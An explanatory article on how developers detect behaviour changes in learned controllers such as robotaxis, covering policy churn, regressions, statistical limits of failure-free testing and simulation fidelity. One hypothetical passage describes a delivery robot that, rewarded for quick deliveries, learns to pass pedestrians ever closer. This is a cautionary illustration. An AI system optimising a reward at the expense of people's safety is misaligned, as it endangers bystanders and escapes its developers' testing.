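# Detecting behaviour change in learned controllers before and after deployment

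## Learned controllers and the ways their behaviour changes

A controller is the part of a machine that determines what the machine does next. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. A learned controller uses a trained model, usually a neural network, instead of rules that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers now drive taxis, guide robots and drones, and operate software. Their developers keep replacing them with newer versions, and a new version may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test. To find such differences before they hurt anyone, developers test each version in simulation, release it in stages and monitor it in use. The robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 show that these checks still miss some differences.

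### The closed loop

A controller works in a closed loop. It takes in an observation and outputs an action, the action changes the world, and the next observation comes from the changed world. In a car this happens many times a second.

A rule-based controller for a car would contain lines such as "if the gap ahead is shorter than the stopping distance, brake". An engineer can find that line and work out when it applies. A trained network has no such line because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts together until the outputs fit the data. Engineers accept this because they have no workable alternative. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic alone.

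Working systems are often layered. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, used to rely on many small modules, each for a task such as detecting pedestrians or tracking cars. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move to a few large models, with a separate validation layer that checks every path they propose against physical limits and traffic law. The company describes that layer as AI-based too. Some competitors rely on a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data straight into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this adds risk, though Waymo has an interest in making that argument. For detecting behaviour change, a layered system has the practical advantage of intermediate outputs to compare, such as the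 list of objects it has recognised.

The loop matters because an error affects what happens later. If a car's heading is half a degree off and nothing corrects it, after 100 metres the car is almost 90 centimetres to one side, enough to put a car of ordinary width over the edge of an ordinary lane. Many driving models learn by imitation. Developers record an expert driver and train the model to reproduce the expert's action for each observation. The expert rarely crossed the edge of the lane, so the model has few examples of what to do there. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, starts from this mismatch. Training reduces the error on states that the expert visited, but in use the model's own small errors carry it into states that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more errors and drifts further. The textbook *An Introduction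 to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this covariate shift and compounding errors.

A common remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which lets the model drive, asks the expert for the right action in the states the model reaches, and adds those states to the training data with the expert's actions. Letting a half-trained model drive is hazardous, so *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) restricts data collection to steering controllers with a stability certificate.

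A good score on recorded data is weak evidence of good driving. In log replay, developers feed a controller recorded sensor data and note what it would have done. The surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car, which Waymo likens to stepping into a video. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, collects some of the evidence. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, a model can score well on the usual error measure by simply extrapolating its current motion. In closed-loop tests with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle, two well-known research models, UniAD and VAD, collided in 89% and 93% of runs. These tests are emergencies, much harder than everyday driving, so the figures should not be read as crash rates, but they are very poor for models that do well on recorded data.

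### Why nobody can test every input

Developers could test a small enough controller on every possible combination of inputs. Suppose a controller has five inputs, such as speed and four distances, and each has 100 levels. That gives 100⁵, or 10¹⁰, combinations. A computer that checks a million of them a second would finish in under three hours.

If the controller's input is a single one-megapixel colour image, with three colour channels per pixel and 8 bits per channel, it receives 24 million bits. The number of possible images is 2 to the power of 24,000,000, or about 10 to the power of 7,224,720. By comparison, the observable universe has something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. A ten-minute drive at ten images a second produces a sequence of 6,000 images, which multiplies the exponent by 6,000, to about 43 billion. Real vehicles take in much more data. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars (laser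 scanners) and six radars for the sixth generation of its system, and according to Electrek the main camera has 17 megapixels.

These numbers overstate the problem, because almost all possible images are coloured noise that no camera will ever record, and two images that differ in one pixel should produce the same action. But nobody can describe the realistic images precisely enough for a program to list them, and a trained network is not guaranteed to treat similar images alike. Testers can therefore only sample inputs, unless they have a mathematical proof that covers a whole region of inputs at once.

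The other difficulty is knowing the right answer for each input, which a faster computer would not help with. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton, then a vehicle safety director at Bosch, lists this among the obstacles to testing because there is no detailed specification of what an automated car should do under all possible conditions, so testers struggle to define a pass. He adds that if road tests were the only evidence, testers would have to start again after every change to the function or its environment.

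### What retraining does

A developer who edits a line of ordinary code knows roughly where to look for the effects: in the runs that reach that line and in the parts of the program that use its result. Standard tools can trace the dependencies between pieces of code. This does not guarantee safety. Sculley and colleagues recall that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

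Retraining leaves no such trail. A training step shifts the network's weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples, but the network uses the same weights for every other input. A small shift Δw changes the output f(x) at any input x by roughly ∇f(x) · Δw, where ∇f(x) measures how sensitive that output is to each weight. Ordinary training does not force this product to be zero for inputs outside the batch. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls the resulting unexpected changes "churn".

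In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) measured how much a single update changes a network's behaviour. Their networks play Atari video games by scoring every available action and taking the one with the highest score. One update changed the top action in about 10% of game states. They had also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when game scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the top action in about 5% of states. In one set of experiments, the only modification that made a large difference was replacing the deep network with a linear model, which points to the deep network itself as a cause.

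An Atari player is very different from a car, and the measure is sensitive to small changes. When two actions have nearly equal scores, a tiny shift changes which one the network picks, and churn fell with a training method that widens the gap between the best action and the next. The 10% figure also does not carry over to the difference between two releases, because a release is the product of a whole training run. The late-training result should worry a tester because two snapshots of a network can earn the same average score and still act differently in many states, which makes equal scores poor evidence of equal behaviour.

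Retraining on new examples is only one way to cause this. Sculley and colleagues coined the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything" for machine-learning systems, and they apply it to input signals, learning settings, data selection and practically every other adjustment a developer can make.

### Change, fault and regression

Most behaviour changes are intended, because developers retrain a controller to make it do something differently. A change is different from a fault, which is wrong behaviour, whether or not it is new. For example, a car that has always stopped too close to pedestrian crossings has a fault even though its behaviour has not changed. If the next version also gives cyclists more room, that change is presumably not a fault.

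A regression is a behaviour change in which the new version does worse than the old one in some situation. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that the term comes from the software industry. A version can regress while its average improves. Suppose the old version handles 970 of 1,000 test situations and the new one handles 980. The new version may have fixed ten failures and broken none, or it may have fixed all 30 old failures and broken 20 situations that the old version handled. If those 20 all involve cyclists at dusk, the new version is worse at handling cyclists at dusk despite its better average. Research on image classifiers calls the broken cases negative flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that they are to be expected because training reduces the probability of error over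 all samples together, without constraining any particular sample or region.

A list of differences between two versions is therefore not enough, since someone has to separate the wanted ones from the rest. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo does this. The company compares predicted collision rates with those of earlier releases to look for regressions, and it tracks further measures from release to release to confirm that an update improves performance and behaves as expected. That last check is meaningful only if the developers decide what they expect before they see the results.

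### Four sources of behaviour change

The most obvious source of behaviour change is a new version of the controller. The other three are new surroundings, a change in the hardware or a connected component, and continued learning during use. A hypothetical pavement delivery robot can illustrate all four.

Developers first retrain a learned controller because it waits too long at kerbs. The new version crosses more briskly, as they wanted, but it also passes open shop doors faster, which they did not intend.

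Then they send the same software to a city with trams. The robot treats the groove of a tram rail as a painted line and gets a wheel stuck. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a controller meets in use and those it met in training or testing. It is easy to confuse with leaving the operating domain, the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a controller is allowed to run. (The car industry's term is "operational design domain", and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition.) A controller can stay inside its operating domain and still meet a shifted distribution. For example, Favarò and colleagues point out that the same range of rainfall may be in scope for two cities, but one may get much more of it. When Waymo enters a new city, it compares its driving there with an established baseline to find local peculiarities.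 Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) reports that these become fewer with every city, though it gives no count. In a closed loop, the controller itself can also cause the shift, as with the car that drifts out of its lane.

The third change comes from a supplier, who corrects an error in the robot's distance sensor. The sensor had always reported obstacles as five centimetres nearer than they were, and the robot had learned to stop at a reading of 25 centimetres, which left a true gap of 30. After the correction, the robot still stops at a reading of 25, but the true gap is now 25. Sculley and colleagues warn that silently improving a miscalibrated signal can disrupt a model that has adapted to it. Hardware changes in real fleets can be much larger. Electrek reports that Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, down from 29 in the previous one.

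Finally, the makers let the robot adjust its own weights each night and reward it for quick deliveries. Pedestrians tend to step aside for it, so cutting close to them saves time, and over some weeks the robot passes people closer and closer. Its behaviour changes gradually, without a release that the makers could test. Sculley and colleagues observe that live systems that update over time often influence their own behaviour, which makes them hard to analyse in advance. Waymo avoids the problem by not letting its cars learn freely on the road. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the system learns in simulation and from fleet data, and the improved driver reaches the cars only after safety approval. Anything the system learns from use therefore arrives as a new version, which the company can test.

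Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) applies the same review to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. That seems right, because these changes can combine. If a fleet gets new software, new cameras and a new city in the same month and then starts braking oddly, its developers have three possible causes to investigate.

### From simulation to the fleet

Any of these changes can stay hidden until the right situation occurs. Exposure is the number of miles, hours or encounters in which a given behaviour could have appeared, and total mileage can be a poor measure of it. If a fleet drives a million miles in a month and meets 40 stopped school buses, its exposure for behaviour around stopped school buses, the subject of one robotaxi recall, is 40 encounters. Favarò and colleagues describe capping a fleet's mileage as a way to bound exposure and so limit risk. Such a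 cap also limits how much the developers can learn about the fleet's behaviour.

Developers usually increase a new version's exposure in steps. They first run it in simulation, where a crash harms no one and rare events can be repeated freely. Next they drive it on a closed course, partly to check the simulator. Waymo (2020), for example, tests there whether hard braking in the simulation matches hard braking by the real car. In shadow running, the new version receives live inputs and computes its actions while the old version keeps control. The new version then takes control in a small cohort, the group of vehicles or users that receives it first. When Waymo began driverless operation in four more cities in 2026, its own employees were the first riders. If the version meets a written condition, called a gate, it moves on to a larger share of the fleet and eventually to all of it. Developers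 monitor it throughout, and if something goes wrong they can restrict the fleet or return it to the earlier version (a rollback).

Parts of this sequence are becoming law. UN News (2026) reports that new global rules for automated driving require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. A summary of one of the texts, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), also includes monitoring and reporting after deployment. A companion UN regulation on vehicle approval is still a draft. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

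## What a run of failure-free tests can show

A controller that fails once in a thousand encounters will usually get through a hundred without failing. If a new version completes its simulations, closed-course tests and first month with a small cohort without a failure, that is encouraging, but it does not rule out occasional failures. Statistical methods can estimate which failure rates a clean run rules out, but for the rarest and worst failures it rules out little.

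### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the controller fails in one test. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failure in another, the probability of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject every value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives is the solution of

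(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n failure-free tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 such tests give a bound of about 1%.

Here n is the number of times the controller has faced the situation being tested, not total mileage. A fleet that meets 40 stopped school buses and handles every one correctly could still have a failure rate of about 7% around them.

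The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a failure-free run this long would occur less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs some belief about the rate from before the tests.

### How many miles a car would need

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If each mile is a test, the number of miles without a death that a fleet needs in order to claim a rate no worse than this is

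n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

This is the easiest case because it assumes that nobody dies. A car as safe as human drivers would kill three people on average in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of completing that distance without a death. A car twice as safe would have about a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe about 74%. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when failures do occur. The results for three kinds of event are below, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

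| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

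At the distances in the last row, the fleet has an 80% chance of showing that it is better if it really is 20% better. If it is only 5% better, the distance needed to show this for deaths rises to 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years to drive.

The estimate in years can fairly be criticised for assuming only a hundred cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor calculates that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A larger fleet would take less time, but it would still have to drive the same number of miles. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are already enough for every injury and crash figure in the table, though for none of the figures on deaths. However, those miles came from a succession of software versions,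 and the mileage requirements assume a car that never changes.

### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before developers of self-driving cars did. An often quoted target for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The death rate with human drivers on American roads is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles per hour, so the aviation target is about 270 times stricter.

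Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion could conclude from t₀ hours of operation without a failure. They found that the probability of surviving a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of 10⁹ failure-free hours therefore requires 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. One can argue about how they represent having no opinion, but as they say, such objections cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

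Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They took a requirement of a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. To see one failure, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

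They also considered two ways to avoid such long tests. The first is to test faster than real time. For a system that receives one input a day, this cuts the wait to 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second and already uses most of its computer's capacity, so there is little room to speed up its tests. The second is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability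 less.

Developers of learned controllers can now run far more than 10,000 copies in simulation. If none fail, the larger number of tests gives a tighter bound on the failure rate, but that bound applies only to behaviour in the simulator.

Standards bodies have mostly accepted the limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. British nuclear guidelines went further, according to Littlewood and Strigini, and barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers then have to design the plant so that it does not need more reliable software.

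### Counting what developers knew beforehand

A car's developers know more before testing than Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who knew nothing. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* raises this objection to the RAND calculation, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence before it drives.

Bayesian inference is the standard way to include such knowledge. The assessor writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But the assessor may have good grounds for only one or two facts about this distribution and have to invent the rest. When the tests produce few or no failures, the invented parts can determine the answer. In a 2021 talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini complains that engineers who follow the common advice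 have to pretend to know more than they do.

Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the invention. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, set it out for cars. The assessor wants to claim that the rate of fatal events per mile is at most p, and begins with two statements:

- With probability θ, the rate is no higher than ε, an engineering goal stricter than p.
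- The rate cannot be lower than some tiny value, since tyres burst and engines fail even in a car with perfect software.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence in the claim once the results are in. For a clean run, this worst prior has a simple shape. All of the probability θ sits at ε, the highest rate that the first statement allows, because a clean run would favour any lower rate more strongly. The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest kind of dangerous car to expose by driving it. None of it sits between ε and p, where it would support the claim. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the rate is at most p after n clean miles:

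θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose p is the death rate for human drivers, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the goal ε is a hundred times lower. For an assessor to go from 90% to 95% confidence that the car meets the goal, the odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1. Since n miles without a death multiply the odds by roughly e^(n(p − ε)), the assessor needs ln(2.1)/(p − ε), or 69 million miles. This is a quarter of the RAND figure, although "95% confidence" means something different in the two calculations. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million miles.

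The reduction in required miles comes almost entirely from the prior. Those 69 million miles raised the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, and the 90% was already a strong belief that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on simple safety monitors, separate from the learned parts, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They concede that nobody has yet worked out how to justify priors as strong as these claims need. The result is also fragile, because by their formula a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, with the lowest possible rate set at 10⁻¹⁵ as in their example.

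Strigini suggests making claims only about the next period of operation and expanding the fleet as its safe record grows.

### Whether the old version's miles count

These calculations assume a "finalised" version driving in unchanging conditions, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) put it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. But developers release updates, and on a strict reading, each update resets the count of failure-free miles to zero, which Strigini says "seems crazy" when the update was meant to make the car safer.

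Counting all the miles driven before a software update can make the new version look safer than it is. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. A record of steady improvement does not remove this risk. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted several trend models to 51 months of Waymo's reports of disengagements, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. Some of the models predicted quite well, but if the latest update had made the car much more dangerous, none of them could have detected the change before the next failure.

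Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, looked for a way to give the old version's record partial weight as evidence about the new version. Earlier work had assumed only that the assessor has some overall confidence, φ, that the new version's probability of failure per trip is no higher than the old version's. In one example under this assumption, after about 500 million failure-free trips by the old version, further failure-free trips by it lowered confidence in the new one. Such a long record makes it nearly certain that the old version is extremely safe. In the worst prior the assumption allows, the cases in which the update made things worse are exactly those in which the old version was extremely safe.

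Their remedy is a stronger assumption, "unconditional improvement": whatever the true value of X_A, the new version is at least as safe with probability φ. The old version's clean record then never counts against the new one. As that record grows without limit, the confidence that X_B is below the required level p approaches

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where n now counts only the new version's clean trips. This is the earlier formula with φ in place of θ. A very long record for the old version therefore lets the assessor replace "how sure am I that the new version meets its goal?" with "how sure am I that the update was an improvement?". That helps if the second confidence is the higher one. Before the new version has made any trips, the formula reduces to φ, so no amount of old driving can make the assessor surer of the new version than of the improvement.

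The conclusion depends on whether the assumption holds. It is reasonable when engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car, because the new system should then fail only in situations where the old one failed too. It is much harder to defend for retraining, which can make the car fail in situations that the old version handled. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues say that an update meant to improve performance may not improve safety. They have proved the result only in the limit of an infinitely long record for the old system, not for the finite records that developers have.

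In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, a follow-up from August 2026, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao give figures for a finite record, but for a change of surroundings instead of software. They imagine a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. Hazardous situations make up 14% of winter situations and 9% of summer ones, and on this basis they set φ at 0.9. They want to claim that the car fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter record, confidence in this claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it to 0.899, where it levels off. In this example, 1,000 winter situations are worth about 120 summer ones.

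An exchange rate of eight to one is useful but modest, given that the car did not change and the new season was easier. The 0.9 is also a judgement, since no formula derives it from 14% and 9%. The example uses the weaker, overall assumption about improvement. Confidence does not decrease over the range shown, but that range stops at 1,000 winter situations. Extending the framework to software updates is left for future work.

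### Failure records without detail

Once a failure occurs, the amount of detail recorded about it matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre a car plans and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard, but some logs record only that it failed. Leaving out the type of failure makes no difference to the number of failure-free decisions an assessor needs while there are no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after one.

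Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never misses a hazard and fails only through rare false alarms. If the actual monitor then misses a hazard, it cannot be a good monitor of that kind. Under the worst prior, confidence drops to zero and no number of clean decisions restores it. An assessor whose log records failures without their type would treat the same miss as ordinary bad luck and calculate a finite number of clean decisions to make up for it.

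The gap shrinks but stays large if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. In an example with about 9 × 10¹¹ failure-free decisions before the failure, the assessor who knew its type needed about 10¹³ more, a thousand times as many as the assessor with the coarse log would have needed.

Salako and Muhammad describe their reliability targets as illustrative, and the gap would presumably be smaller with less extreme numbers. Its direction should still worry an assessor, because someone who uses the most pessimistic prior available can still be too optimistic. The prior is pessimistic only relative to the data used. Their simple correction is to calculate the confidence for every way of dividing the failures between the two types and use the lowest result. Filling in the missing detail afterwards may be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, someone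 has to work out whether there would have been one without the braking.

### Tests that repeat each other, and tests unlike real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. If 300 clean tests consist of three situations, each run 100 times with changes too small to affect the result, they provide only as much evidence as three independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 63% instead of 1%.

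Real failures can also cluster, for instance when a sudden change in driving conditions causes a car to make several mistakes in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined how confidence changes when the assessor is not sure that tests are independent. In one example, the assessor starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. Each failure-free test adds confidence in that claim if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but with any suspicion that failures cluster, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though every test passes.

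A very long run without failures can lower confidence in a system's reliability. A good system whose rare failures occur independently will fail if the run is long enough. An endless clean run is therefore better explained by something else, such as tests that are too easy or a scoring method that misses failures. The model represents this as a system whose failures all occur together, so that it will almost certainly produce a clean run of any length even though it is not reliable enough. A few isolated failures can then raise confidence, because they are evidence against clustering. This is a worst-case result and does not show that long clean runs are usually a bad sign, but it suggests that testers should check the tests after a very long clean run before adding more.

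The tests also have to resemble real use. Under Salako and Zhao's strict definition, each test case must be as likely in testing as in operation. Suppose a car completes 1,000 clean test trips, of which ten are at night in the rain. The bound on its overall failure rate is 0.3%, but the bound for night-time rain, based on just ten trips, is 26%. If the car then moves to a city where a fifth of all trips are at night in the rain, it could be failing on 5% of its trips without contradicting the test record. Testers may include hard situations more often than they occur in real use, as long as they reweight the results to match the real frequencies.

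In a closed loop, an update can change how often the controller meets each situation. For example, if the new version leaves a larger gap to the car in front, more drivers may cut in, so even a perfect sample of the old version's driving would not exactly represent what the new version will face.

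## How simulation tests are built and how well they predict real behaviour

A simulation test with no failures puts an upper bound on the controller's failure rate only in the simulator. Whether that bound also holds on the road depends on how the simulator generates what the controller sees and the movement of everything around the vehicle.

### A simulated test, step by step

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a complete test chain for automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a car park's entrance and the car parks itself.

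The testers first choose a scenario, in this case one where two pedestrians walk out from between parked cars. The nearer pedestrian hides the other from the car's camera, and the hidden one steps into the car's path. The testers then create many concrete tests by picking values from the ranges set by the operating domain, such as a speed of no more than 2.8 metres per second. A search program can look for the combinations of values most likely to end in a collision.

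The simulator then draws the scene as the camera would see it, and an object detector, a trained network, turns the image into a list of objects. Testers can instead skip the image and give the planner the true position of every object, which is simpler but leaves out the detector's mistakes. In this project the detector usually failed to recognise animals because they were missing from its training data, and a test with true positions would not have shown that.

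The simulated pedestrians can follow a script. The planner sets a path and a speed, an emergency function brakes if someone is too close, and a vehicle model calculates how the car responds. The car's new position determines the next image, and the cycle repeats until the scenario ends.

Finally, a program scores the run. The main rule here is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian. A controller can satisfy many such rules by doing nothing. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms on household tasks. Three controllers without task-specific training kept to the safety rules in 78% to 83% of runs, but in at least half of those safe runs the arm never engaged with the objects. Scoring only success would miss safety violations, because even after training on the tasks, 6% to 21% of each controller's successful runs broke a safety rule.

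### Why a replay stops being valid

Log replay avoids most of this work and looks realistic, because the images and traffic come from a real drive. However, it is valid only while the new version does roughly what the recorded one did.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second. In the recording, the old version starts braking 30 metres before the crossing, at a gentle 2 m/s², and stops five metres short of it. A pedestrian sees the car slowing down and steps out after three seconds. A flaw in the new version makes it start braking two seconds later.

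Log replay makes the flaw look harmless because it tests the new version in a state that only the old version reaches. The images come from the old drive whatever the new version does, so after two seconds they show the crossing 14 metres away, and the recorded speed is down to 6 m/s. Stopping before the crossing then takes a deceleration of 6²/(2 × 14), or about 1.3 m/s², and the new version brakes at about that rate. On the road, it would by then be 10 metres from the crossing and still doing 10 m/s, so it would have to brake hard, at 5 m/s².

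The developers could redraw the images from wherever the new version takes the car, while the pedestrian still repeats the recorded movements. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports tests in which the driving simulator AlpaSim ran this way, with ten updates a second. In the example, the pedestrian would now step out when the car is 2.5 metres away and moving at 5 m/s. A real person would probably have stayed on the kerb, so the near miss is partly an artefact. Full closed-loop simulation also replaces the recorded pedestrian with a model that reacts to the car, although *DriveE2E* (2025) warns that such models may be unstable or unrealistic.

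The two kinds of test can give very different results. UniAD, one of the driving models that collided in so many simulated emergencies, scores 83.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM, which uses recorded scenes without feedback. In the closed-loop test Bench2Drive, it succeeds on only 16% of routes, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). The two tests also use different scenes and scoring, so feedback may not explain the whole difference. Replay can also underrate a model because, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, measures based on recordings often penalise a manoeuvre that differs from the recorded one but is just as good.

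Replay remains the better tool for some questions. In *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024) studied how rain, glare and darkness affect openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They moved a virtual car along a fixed path and changed only the weather and light, so any difference in the network's output had to come from the images. In a closed loop, an early error would have changed the car's path and therefore all the later images.

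### Where the simulated world comes from

The oldest kind of simulator is a physics engine, a program that calculates motion and contact from equations and draws the scene with computer graphics. CARLA, which Beck and colleagues used, is a well-known example for driving. Testers can control everything in these simulators and repeat any run, but somebody has to build every object, and the images look synthetic. Contact physics is also a problem for robot arms, because whether a cup slips depends on friction and weight distribution that nobody has measured.

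Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that a simulation does not have to copy the real setup exactly. Their simulator, SIMPLER, only had to be realistic enough that controllers that do better on the real robot also do better in simulation. To match the real arm's movement, they sent recorded commands to the simulated arm and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until it followed the recorded path. To match the real view, they put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects.

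Another approach is to reconstruct the scene from a log. Software turns the recorded images into a three-dimensional model, often made of millions of small translucent blobs ("Gaussian splats"), and renders it from new positions. *Instant NuRec* (2026) cuts the time per scene from about 75 minutes to 1.5 seconds and ranks five controller configurations in the same order as the slower method. That comparison is between two simulators, so it shows only that the faster method can replace the slower one. Reconstruction also gets worse away from the recorded route, because the cameras did not record hidden areas, such as the space behind a parked van. *AETHER* (2026) therefore defines a "trust region" for such views, calibrated on perception.

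A simulation of a reconstructed street also needs road users who react to the controller being tested. Developers can train models of these road users on recorded traffic, but the models are learned controllers too, and they also tend to drift into states that their training data did not cover. In addition, the recorded people were reacting to the drivers around them, so if a new version of the controller behaves in a way that no recorded driver did, the models have to extrapolate. *WorldOcc* (2026) contrasts traffic models that only imitate recordings with its own, which can learn other behaviour inside the simulator. This makes the simulated traffic more varied, but not necessarily more realistic.

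The newest kind of simulator is the world model, a network that uses the scene so far and the controller's action to generate what the sensors would register next. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, Waymo's model can generate situations its cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. It generates lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's actions, rearranging the road and its users, or describing the weather and time of day in words. They can also use a recorded drive to test whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

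Waymo says its model stays realistic on routes where a reconstruction would break down. It supports this with example videos, but its announcement doesn't include any measurement of how closely the car's behaviour in the generated world matches its behaviour on the road. A simulated encounter with an elephant is also hard to check, since there is no real one to compare it with. Waymo acknowledges that long scenes are harder to keep stable and uses a more efficient variant of the model for them.

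### Measuring the simulation gap

Developers also have to test the simulator. Simon Burton says in a University of York article that simulation can justify less real-world testing only after someone has validated its fidelity.

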